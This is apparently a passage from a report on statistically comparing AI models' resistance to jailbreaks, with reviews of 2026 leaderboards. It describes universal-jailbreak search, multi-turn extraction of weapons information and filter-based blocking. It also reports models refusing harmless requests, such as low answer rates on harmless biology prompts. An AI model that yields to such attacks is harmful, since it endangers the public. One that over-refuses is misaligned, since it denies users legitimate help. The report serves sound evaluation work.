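Both models were tested on all 200 goals, so the weights here only change the mix of goals that the rates describe. Standardization matters more when models are tested on different goals. Human testers who can choose their goals have little reason to attack Permissive with contested requests, since it usually answers them anyway. Suppose they try only agreed harms on Permissive, while 10% of their goals on Strict are agreed harms and 90% are contested requests. With the stratum rates above, Strict would fail on 7.6% of its goals and Permissive on 6%. Permissive would look safer even though it fails more often in both strata.

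Reweighting can correct this only if the testers tried some goals from every stratum on every model. Here they have no failure rate for Permissive on contested requests, and reweighting cannot produce one, so they have to either run those attacks or limit the comparison to agreed harms.

The weights determine what the adjusted rate estimates, so the best person to choose them is whoever will act on the result. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the weights are the strata's shares of the goal distribution, D. A company that plans to deploy one of the models can estimate these shares from the harmful requests its existing service receives. For a public comparison, the testers should set the weights before running any attacks. The developers shouldn't choose them, because each would benefit from giving more weight to the topics on which its own model does well.

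Strict has the lower failure rate in both strata, so it comes out ahead under any weighting. But this result depends on the labels. Without the 24 goals that the two raters disputed, Permissive fails on 2.2% of agreed harms and Strict on 3.3%, and Permissive comes out ahead if agreed harms get more than about 98% of the weight. A tester who saw these results before setting the weights could therefore determine the winner by giving agreed harms 95% or 100% of the weight.

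### Subtracting the failures that needed no attack

A popular shortcut is to send every goal plainly first, with no attack, and subtract that failure rate from the rate under attack. Whatever remains should be the effect of the attack. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, built its jailbreak benchmark around this idea. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define its main measure as

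Resilience Gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack

where the safe rate is the share of responses that the judge considers harmless.

In the invented example, suppose Strict complied with 2 of the 200 goals when testers sent them plainly, both contested requests. Permissive complied with 72, of which 70 were contested requests and 2 were agreed harms. Under attack, the totals rose to 12 and 76. Strict's gap is 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points and Permissive's is 38 − 36 = 2. Permissive appears more resilient, but it already complied with 36% of the goals without an attack, so its gap could not have exceeded 64 points, while Strict's could have reached 99. A model that answers every harmful request without an attack has a gap of zero, as does a program that refuses everything.

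MLCommons' own results show the same effect. Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard to 39 open-weight language models, whose names they withheld. They then rewrote every prompt with every attack tactic in their collection, so every model received the same mix of prompts and tactics. The average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%.

| Hazard | Safe rate without attacks | Safe rate under attack | Drop in points |
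|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 |
| Violent crimes | 75.18% | 55.85% | 19.33 |
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 |

Hate had the highest safe rate of the 12 hazards without attacks and the largest drop under attack. Sexual content had the lowest safe rate without attacks and the smallest drop, so the models count as most "resilient" on it, even though they gave more harmful responses on it under attack than on any other hazard. Across all 12 hazards, the correlation between the initial safe rate and the drop is 0.92, or 0.75 without sexual content. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the drop is calculated from the initial rate.

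Under attack, the models lost 11% of their safe responses on sexual content, compared with 25% overall. These percentages are relative to the starting rates, so a lower starting rate doesn't fully explain the smaller drop. One possible reason is that developers' policies on sexual content differ widely. Some of the models may have been allowed to answer the milder prompts, leaving only extreme ones that they refused with or without an attack.

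The gap is also a net figure, because an attack can confuse a model so badly that it gives a harmless reply to a request it had previously answered. With 200 goals, 10 new failures produce a gap of 5 points, and so do 40 new failures combined with 30 former failures that became harmless replies. An attacker who can try each goal with and without the attack would benefit from all 40 new failures. Goel and colleagues therefore count changes in each direction separately.

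The judge's errors may also account for some of the drop. When Goel and colleagues checked the judge on attacked prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses and missed 17.1% of harmful ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 29.7% of any set of responses, but it flagged only about 20% of responses to prompts without an attack. It almost certainly had a lower false positive rate on those prompts, so subtracting one flag rate from the other doesn't cancel its errors.

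The size of the gap also depends on how the tester weights the attacks. MLCommons weights every tactic equally, although the two most effective had large effects and the least effective had almost none. If ten tactics each lowered a model's safe rate by 30 points, adding ten with no effect would halve its gap to 15 points. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on the choice of tactics, and they want the tactics to represent how people attack systems in practice.

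The Resilience Gap is more useful for following one system over time than for ranking several, if both safe rates appear beside it, as they do in MLCommons' reports. Goel and colleagues suggest that a company could set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before releasing a system. But the company could meet that limit by letting its model answer more of the harmful requests made without an attack, so it also needs a minimum safe rate under attack.

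MLCommons has since become more cautious about publishing comparisons. In February, MLCommons (2026) introduced version 0.7 with the statement "This is not a Benchmark release". Version 0.7 keeps the paired tests, with and without attacks, but includes no scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, so comparative results could have misled readers. They expect a later benchmark to include that analysis, a justified plan for sampling attacks, and code that outsiders can audit. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 (*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*), but in June its benchmark page still listed the draft version 0.5.

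### Counting only the goals that a model refused

Another shortcut is to drop the goals that a model met without an attack and calculate the success rate on the rest. This is appealing because nobody can tell whether a jailbreak worked on a request that the model would have answered anyway. Goel and colleagues say that testers need a standard set of prompts that models refuse, but the models they tested gave harmful responses to about a fifth of the paper's own prompts before any attack.

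Strict refused 198 goals without an attack and failed on 10 of them under attack, or 5.1%. Permissive refused 128 and failed on 4, or 3.1%. Permissive again has the lower rate, but the two rates now cover different goals, since Strict's 198 include 98 contested requests and Permissive's 128 include only 30. Permissive's developer allows those 30 requests, so refusing them was a mistake under its own policy, but continuing to refuse them under attack lowers Permissive's failure rate.

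On the agreed harms, this kind of conditioning separates failures caused by an attack from failures that needed none. Strict refused all 100 of these requests without an attack, then failed on 4 when attacked. Permissive refused 98 without an attack and also failed on 4 when attacked. The attacks were about equally effective against the two models, and Permissive's two extra failures needed no attack. This distinction is useful to a developer, who would fix those two failures differently. The main comparison should still include them, because anyone could get the same harmful responses just by asking. Excluding them would lower Permissive's failure rate by leaving out its most serious failures.

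Testers could also keep only the goals that every model refused without an attack. All the models would then face the same goals, but the set shrinks as testers add models, and a single very compliant model can remove most of it. The set also depends on chance if testers send each plain request only once, because a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next.

### A regression with a term for permission

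Standardization becomes awkward when testers have used many goals and attacks, and not all of them on every model. A regression can estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. One suitable form is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = gⱼ + aₖ − θₘ + γₘ × zₘⱼ

Here p is the chance that attack k gets model m to meet goal j, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of success. On the right, gⱼ is how easy the goal is, aₖ is how strong the attack is and θₘ is how robust the model is. The term zₘⱼ is 1 if the model's policy permits the request and 0 if it doesn't, and γₘ is how much permission raises the log-odds. Only differences in θ are meaningful, so the tester sets one model's θ to zero.

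Log-odds are useful because the difference between two models can stay the same on that scale as attacks get stronger. A 4% success rate has log-odds of −3.18 and a 6% rate has −2.75, a difference of 0.43. A stronger attack that adds 1 to each model's log-odds raises the rates to 10.2% and 14.8%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 4.6 but is still 0.43 in log-odds.

Suppose we treat the invented test as a single attack and assume that all goals within a stratum are equally easy. Strict's developer forbids both the agreed harms and the contested requests, so we can estimate from Strict's failure rates of 4% and 8% that the contested requests are easier by 0.74 in log-odds. If Permissive's developer had also forbidden them, we would expect Permissive to fail on about 12%. It complied with 70%, and the permission term accounts for the difference with a γ of 2.86. The odds of a successful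 attack on Permissive are then 1.5 times those on Strict, the same ratio as on the agreed harms alone. If the tester leaves out the permission term, the regression attributes Permissive's compliance with contested requests to weakness, and the odds appear to be about 16 times as high.

Robustness means how well a model keeps to the refusals its developer wants. A permitted request calls for no such refusal, so the response to it is not evidence for or against robustness. The estimate of γ would differ depending on whether Permissive complied with 20% or 95% of the contested requests, but the estimate of θ would not.

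This only works if each model has its own γ. If the tester used a single value for all models and added a third model that complied with 95% of the requests its developer permits, the shared γ would rise and Permissive's 70% would look low by comparison. The regression would then overestimate Permissive's robustness because Permissive refused requests that it was supposed to answer. A simpler approach is to leave permitted requests out of the regression and report them separately.

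The regression can't show whether a developer was right to permit a request, because the tester enters the "permitted" label as a fact. If a developer permitted help with nerve agents, compliance would not count against its model's robustness, any more than compliance with a permitted request for erotica would. If a developer permitted everything, no responses would be left for estimating its model's robustness.

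The regression also assumes that a stronger attack raises the log-odds equally for every model. Goel and colleagues found that models vary widely in how they respond to individual tactics. The two Qwen models compared earlier ranked in a different order for different types of attack, which no single θ can represent. When these differences are large, the tester should estimate robustness separately for each type of attack.

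### Item response theory

Exam designers have a well-developed version of this regression, called item response theory, which they use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The two-parameter form, applied to safety, gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(θ − d)])

where θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test item and b is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. Stanford AIMS Lab treats attack strength as the difficulty. For forbidden requests, the regression above is the special case in which every item has a discrimination of 1 and the difficulty is the ease of the goal plus the strength of the attack.

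Suppose a model with an ability of 4 faces goals of difficulty 2, and a model with an ability of 3 faces goals of difficulty 0. With a discrimination of 1, they give safe responses 88% and 95% of the time, so the weaker model has the better score. If the tester knows the difficulties, they can estimate each model's ability and rank the two correctly. But someone first has to estimate the difficulties by testing other models on both sets of goals.

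Contested requests cause what exam designers call differential item functioning, where people with equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. A maths question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen cricket, however good they are at maths. A request for erotica works the same way if two models are equally robust but only one developer forbids it. A tester can look for such items by estimating each goal's difficulty separately for different developers' models.

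A large difference shows that something other than general robustness is involved, but doesn't identify the cause. The tester may have misread a policy, one developer may have trained its models on that goal, or the judge may misread one developer's style of refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab compares unequal judge errors to differential item functioning. The method also needs several models from each developer, because with only one each, the effect of a developer's policy is hard to separate from the model's other peculiarities.

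Two studies from 2026 applied item response theory to safety tests on a large scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six benchmarks and found that ability estimates could separate models with nearly identical scores. On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

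Some of that separation depends on very few responses. A score of 95.7% corresponds to 43 unsafe responses, and a score of 99.9% to one. Near the top of the scale, going from one unsafe response to two changes the log-odds as much as going from 43 to about 82. The ability estimates ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Item response theory therefore adds little to a ranking when every model has answered the same items. It is mainly useful for comparing models tested on different items and for identifying which items are worth using.

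In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied what "ability" on these tests consists of by fitting statistical models to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. A single safety ability explained only 47% of the variation between language models and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers called the factor most relevant here refusal strictness. Ability on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. But models with high ability on these two benchmarks tended to do worse on a hard set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, where a high score means answering them (correlations ranged from −0.67 to −0.77).

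The factor analysis is stronger evidence of a trade-off between models than Al Hasan and Biswas's audit because it covers 134 models rather than the audit's 21. It also implies that an ability estimated only from harmful requests partly measures how readily a model refuses. Adjusting for the difficulty of each goal doesn't remove that tendency from the estimate, so the tester still has to measure over-refusal. The other two factors, truthfulness and contextual harm, are less relevant here, and contextual harm may not be a real trait. The two benchmarks that define it are the only ones of the eight scored by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

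A tester with only a handful of models can't estimate difficulty and discrimination reliably. An item that happens to divide the tested models perfectly appears to have infinite discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. With priors that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values, they kept 76%. For a comparison of two models, it is safer to use difficulties already estimated from many other models, or to stay with standardized rates.

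### How many goals a comparison needs

None of these adjustments makes a small difference certain. With 4 failures in 100 goals, the 95% confidence interval for Strict's rate on agreed harms runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Permissive's 6 failures give an interval from 2.8% to 12.5%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when failures are rare.)

Both models faced the same 100 goals, so a paired test can use the results goal by goal. Suppose they share two failures.

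| Invented example | Permissive failed | Permissive did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict failed | 2 | 2 |
| Strict did not fail | 4 | 92 |

McNemar's test ignores the 94 goals on which the models had the same result. If the two were equally robust, each of the other six goals would be equally likely to go against either model, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as four to two, in either direction, is

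2 × (1 + 6 + 15) / 64 = 0.69

The data therefore provide almost no evidence that Strict is more robust, but they don't show that the models are equal either. With six goals, the result would have been significant at the 5% level only if all six had counted against the same model. The 95% interval for Permissive's failure rate minus Strict's runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so Permissive could be slightly more robust than Strict or considerably less robust.

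Testers should work out how many goals they need before they start. For an unpaired comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, the number of goals per model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 1,860 goals per model, while distinguishing 6% from 38% takes only about 22. Small tests can therefore establish large gaps but provide little evidence about how the most robust models rank.

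Testing both models on the same goals can reduce the number of goals needed. If the models fail on the same goals as often as they do in the table, a paired test needs about 1,170. The reduction comes entirely from this overlap, so pairing would not help if the models' failures were unrelated.

Using stronger attacks can help much more. In item response theory, one response provides b²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the probability of a safe response. This is greatest when an attack succeeds half the time, when it is about 6.5 times the value at a 4% success rate. If a stronger attack raised the success rates from 4% and 6% to about 45% and 55%, which preserves the 0.43 difference in log-odds, the tester would need about 340 goals per model instead of 1,860. This assumes the stronger attack is equally strong against both models, and the result would describe robustness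 to that attack rather than the original one.

An observed failure rate of zero also has an interval. If a model never fails in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Zero failures in 1,000 attempts is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million attempts. If the judge misses a quarter of successful attacks, the limit rises to 0.4%. A paired test also can't distinguish a model with no failures in 1,000 attempts from a model with three (p = 0.25).

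### Repeated attempts at the same goal

A thousand attempts rarely contain as much information as a thousand goals. A goal that succeeds once is more likely than average to succeed again, so ten attempts at each of 100 goals are not 1,000 independent trials. With m attempts per goal, the variance of the average success rate is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same goal. If ρ is 0.3, the factor for ten attempts is 3.7, and the 1,000 attempts are worth about 270 independent ones. At a 4% success rate, the margin of error is 2.3 points instead of the 1.2 that the simple formula gives. (Under the beta-binomial model used earlier to predict repeated attempts, ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1).)

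The easiest way to allow for this is a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws goals at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original list. With each goal, it takes every attempt at that goal on every model. It then recalculates the rates and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give the interval. If several goals reword one request, the computer should draw them as a group. In a study of human attackers, it should also resample the attackers.

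This interval accounts for variation across goals of the same kind, but not across attacks. Suppose the gap between two models varies from one attack to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over ten attacks then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, however many goals the testers use. They can reduce this error only by adding attacks. They also need to decide whether their claim is about the ten attacks they tried or about attacks in general.

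### How uncertain a rank is

Readers of a league table tend to remember the order of the models and forget the rates, but the order can be mostly chance. Suppose ten models all truly fail on 5% of goals, and a test tries 100 goals on each. If failures are independent, the luckiest model will typically have a measured failure rate of about 2% and the unluckiest between 8% and 9%. The table would make one model look four times as safe as another. A second test would probably bring the luckiest model's rate back towards 5%.

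The cluster bootstrap can also give an interval for a model's rank. The computer ranks the models again on each set of goals it draws and records each model's position. In the invented test on agreed harms, Strict has fewer failures than Permissive in about 73% of draws, more in 15% and the same number in 12%. Readers told only that Strict "ranks first" would probably overestimate how certain its lead is.

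When a test covers several models, the tester can publish a range of ranks for each one, such as "second to sixth", instead of giving an exact order that the results don't support. If the tester checks every pair for a significant difference, ten models make 45 pairs, and about two of those would be expected to differ at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally robust. The tester should correct for the number of comparisons or choose in advance the few that matter.

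An interval for a rate or a rank applies to one choice of weights and one set of labels. Raising the weight on agreed harms from 50% to 90% changes Permissive's standardized rate by almost 26 points, while the margin of error is about 5 points at the first weighting and 4 at the second. Publishing only one of these rates with its margin would understate the uncertainty, so it is better to publish the rates under each plausible weighting, each with its own interval.

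## What published rankings equalize and what they leave unequal

Between July and December 2026, three organisations published rankings of how well AI models resist harmful requests. They tested mostly different models, attacked them in different ways and counted different things as a failure.

FAR.AI's ranking, documented in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counts universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful goals in at least one of five domains. In July, the researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four main models and found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

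Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a regularly updated site with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models and use both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The score is the chance of a break within one attempt, so lower is better. These are the newest results, from mid-November:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
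| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The newest of the three rankings is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations into one score that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Whose harms count

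Artificial Analysis limits its index to "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use", such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. The index therefore comes close to testing only agreed harms, and disagreements about erotica or campaigning don't affect the score.

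Artificial Analysis drew up a wider taxonomy of risks with NVIDIA, Microsoft and about two dozen supporting organisations. These partners, several of which develop models themselves, identified the harms that concerned them most. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents Microsoft and NVIDIA's work on a shared taxonomy as help for businesses that run open-weight models. Such a business may worry more about leaked customer data than about nerve agents, but leaks don't yet affect the score.

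FAR.AI screened individual requests as well as topics. Half of its 360 goals are technical requests that never mention a harmful purpose, and the other half state the purpose openly. For the technical half, FAR.AI wanted goals that would remain harmful however innocently someone phrased them. Asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd doesn't qualify, because without the stated purpose it's just a question about getting a gun.

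Two outside experts rated each technical goal. They mostly agreed about biology, cyber and nuclear or radiological goals, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses. No outside experts rated the half with openly stated purposes.

FAR.AI then sent every goal to each model ten times without an attack, and counted the model as complying with a goal if any of the ten responses did. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. In the invented comparison, Permissive complied with 36% of the goals before any attack, mostly because its developer allowed them. Grok complied with only 4%, even with ten tries at each goal, so a permissive policy can explain little of its failure rate.

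As another check, FAR.AI asked each model whether a responsible assistant should refuse each goal. Of 1,440 verdicts, 1,439 were "harmful", but FAR.AI counted a blocked or refused question as "harmful". Claude's service had blocked every goal when FAR.AI sent it without an attack, so many of Claude's 360 verdicts may be blocks. A model's verdict can also differ from its developer's policy. The low compliance rates are better evidence that all four developers wanted their models to refuse these requests.

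Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from labeling the goals against each developer's policy. Few requests for help with chemical or biological weapons are likely to be contested, but the experts' disagreements over FAR.AI's chemistry goals suggest that some may be.

### Credit for answering harmless requests

Only the Artificial Analysis score falls when a model refuses harmless requests. It is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. Suppose a strict model refuses x percentage points more of the harmful requests than a permissive one, but answers y points fewer of the harmless ones. If w is the weight on refusals, the strict model ranks higher when

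w > y / (x + y)

If x is at least as large as y, any weight above one half puts the strict model first. If y is larger, the order depends on whether the weight is above a threshold. The thresholds for the three pairs in the section on harmless requests were about 73%, 82% and 93%, so a "refusal-weighted" average could put either model in each pair first. Before relying on a narrow lead in the index, readers should calculate the threshold for the two models and check how close it is to the weight used.

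FAR.AI tested no harmless requests, so a service that blocked every message about chemistry, biology, radiation, explosives or computers would tie for first place with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's service blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests in all five domains, as either a very accurate filter or an indiscriminate one would. There is some reason to check which it was, because a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 37.3% of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts in late October.

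Gray Swan's break rates for chemistry and biology don't take harmless requests into account either, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% may partly reflect over-refusal.

### Bare models and hosted services

A bare model is a trained model running without additional safeguards. A hosted service is a model that a company runs on its own computers, usually with other defences around it. The defences Scale AI lists are filters on what users send, filters on what the model writes, and monitoring of users' activity. A service can therefore block a request before the model writes anything, whereas a bare model has to write the refusal itself.

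FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that AI companies should report tests both with and without safeguards. Tests with safeguards show whether they work, while tests without them show what an attacker could obtain by getting past them or stealing the model.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers to imitate a motivated attacker, who would be unlikely to add them to a downloaded model. This is a sensible way to compare what attackers can get, but it can't show which developer trained its model better.

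Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. Its developer adds a filter to the hosted service that stops some of the requests the model would have answered: 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The service now refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers about 90% of harmless ones. If refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the score and answering harmless ones for 30%, weights chosen only for illustration, the service scores 95.7. The same model released as open weights, without the filter, would score 84.5.

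If a business put its own filter around the open version, the filtered model would handle harmful requests better than 84.5 indicates. The open version may do worse than 84.5 indicates against an attacker, who can leave out the filter and, as *AI Security Leaderboard* points out, also manipulate how an open-weight model generates its responses.

When a provider blocks a prompt before the model sees it, the cloud company Ubicloud leaves that prompt out of the denominator of its safety scores and reports it separately. If a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 15 of the other 20, the service fails on 5% of all requests, but the model fails on 25% of those it received. Without the filter, the model might fail on less than 25% of the full 100, because the filter has probably removed the most obviously harmful requests, which the model would have been most likely to refuse.

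FAR.AI tested hosted services and published how often each one blocked a plain request before the model generated anything. The table averages these block rates across FAR.AI's two sets of goals. "Broken" means that random search found at least one universal jailbreak in that domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
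| Chemical | 39%, broken | 1%, broken | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, broken | 0%, broken | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 88% | 100% |

In the nine cells where the service blocked most plain requests, random search found no universal jailbreaks. It found them in eight of the other eleven. The three exceptions are all GPT-5.6 Sol, so either its training or a safeguard that acts later must have stopped those attacks. Four companies are too few to prove that the filters prevented the jailbreaks, since a company that filters heavily may also put more work into training its model to refuse. But Gemini and Grok resisted only in biology, where their services block most plain requests.

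This fits SecureBio's finding that, by July, almost all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of biology prompts came from a filter. A tester with access to the model without the filter might have judged Gemini's biological safeguards quite differently.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. The DeepSeek rates can't be compared with Grok 4.5's 6.3% (63 in 1,000), because they measure how often attacks succeeded, while Grok's figure is the share of randomly assembled attacks that were universal.

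Gray Swan labels all its newest entries as closed-weight models. Outsiders can normally use such models only through a service, so the models' break rates probably include the effect of any filters in that service.

### Attacks that work on three quarters of a domain

FAR.AI built its attacks by combining 67 known techniques, most of them from public sources, and tested them in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 goals in a domain, then on 12 of 24 others, and finally on 54 of all 72 goals in the domain. Testing in stages saves money without losing many good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

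The 75% threshold is meant to separate reusable attacks from lucky ones. Someone working on a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on most of them is far more useful than one that works once. But all success rates below the threshold count the same. If every attack worked on 70% of the goals tested on a model, that model would have no universal jailbreaks and would tie with one on which no attack ever worked.

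Measurements close to the threshold are also imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 54 of 72 goals, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 64% to 84%. This imprecision probably affects the counts more than the order of the models. When FAR.AI varied the threshold from 60% to 90% in its cost estimates, the order didn't change.

The random attacks are a fair sample of the combinations FAR.AI could have built, so ordinary confidence intervals apply to them. The 95% interval for the share of these attacks that are universal is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. These intervals don't overlap, so chance in the choice of attacks is unlikely to explain Grok's worse result. The intervals don't apply to techniques outside the 67.

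FAR.AI also asked an experienced red-teamer to design 500 attacks from the same techniques. Of these, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, and again none were universal against the other two. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search but only 1.7 times as many among the expert's attacks. The odds that an attack was universal differed more consistently between the two models. They were 3.7 times as high for Grok as for Gemini in the random search and 3.9 times as high among the expert's attacks. This is close to what the regression in the previous section assumes, which is that a stronger set of attacks raises the log-odds by about the same amount for both models.

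A total can also hide a change in one domain. The expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was similar or higher for Grok 4.5. A buyer who cares mainly about biology and one who cares mainly about hacking could reasonably disagree about whether Grok's safeguards had improved.

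### Settings and attacks that were not equal

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI tested the four models under identical conditions. This is nearly true, but the reasoning settings differed. FAR.AI used medium reasoning for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first stage and planned to use high reasoning for any attack that advanced. It used high reasoning for Gemini and Grok throughout. A model that reasons for longer is usually harder to jailbreak because it has more opportunity to detect the attack.

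Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning lowered the multi-turn attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points. In its first stage, FAR.AI tested the two models with no universal jailbreaks at a reasoning setting that should have made them easier to break, so its settings did not favour the winners, which would have been a serious problem. Grok and Gemini might have done even worse at lower settings, which some customers will choose because they are cheaper and faster.

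Excluding adaptive attacks could matter more. FAR.AI left out methods that keep changing an attack in response to the target, because running them on every goal would have cost too much. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Leaving them out may therefore have overstated the robustness of Claude and GPT more than that of Gemini and Grok. The gap between the two pairs is real for fixed attacks, but we don't know how wide it would be under adaptive ones.

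Other tests from 2026 are a reason not to read "none found" as "none exist". GAO's investigators, who did adapt to what they saw, got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), every platform gave details such as targets, timing and methods. The investigators tested the services as they stood in the spring, so their results don't contradict FAR.AI's from July.

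The biology results from FAR.AI and Cisco can both be right, although they seem to conflict more sharply. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of its four main models. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that, in the same month, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%. A model may give way on some goals during a conversation even if no single fixed attack works on three quarters of the goals. The judge's high miss rate in biology also made FAR.AI's 75% threshold harder to reach.

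Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, where people adapt to the models. Its scores may still favour new releases if it replays attacks that people developed against older models.

The one-attempt measure gives an attacker one try at each model, but a persistent attacker will make more. Based on the biological rates alone, GPT-6.2 Astra's best-of-50 rate could be anywhere from 2.9% to 77%, and Gemini 4 Neon's from 6.2% to 96%. The upper limits assume that attempts are independent. The ranges overlap so much that Neon could be the harder model to break after 50 attempts.

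"Attempt" also has more than one meaning on the tracker. In Gray Swan's competition figures, which include 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, an attempt is a single user message. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November, break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not comparable with the breaks per chat from the 2025 challenge, because a chat can contain many messages.

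Artificial Analysis uses common adversarial techniques and plans to add more sophisticated ones. For now, its index is better evidence of how models handle casual misuse than of how they would handle a skilled attacker.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the total spent on random attacks against the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

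An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop at the first. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost for this attacker as roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests, discards those that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests. If a jailbreak works 85% of the time, a test of that size has an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that its success rate is above the 75% threshold. The estimate also goes up if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

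On this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Estimates for a single domain depend heavily on the measure. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, while the technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who stops at the first success.

In the technical report's estimate, raising the threshold above 75% lowers the price of a universal jailbreak, even though fewer attacks then qualify, because proving that an attack clears a higher threshold takes fewer requests. Much of the estimated price is the cost of reaching statistical confidence. A real attacker might skip that step and start using an attack after it had worked a few times.

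FAR.AI had no successes against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol from which to calculate an average cost, so it gives a lower bound of about $14,200. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be universal, and FAR.AI calculates the bound from that percentage. It counts more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

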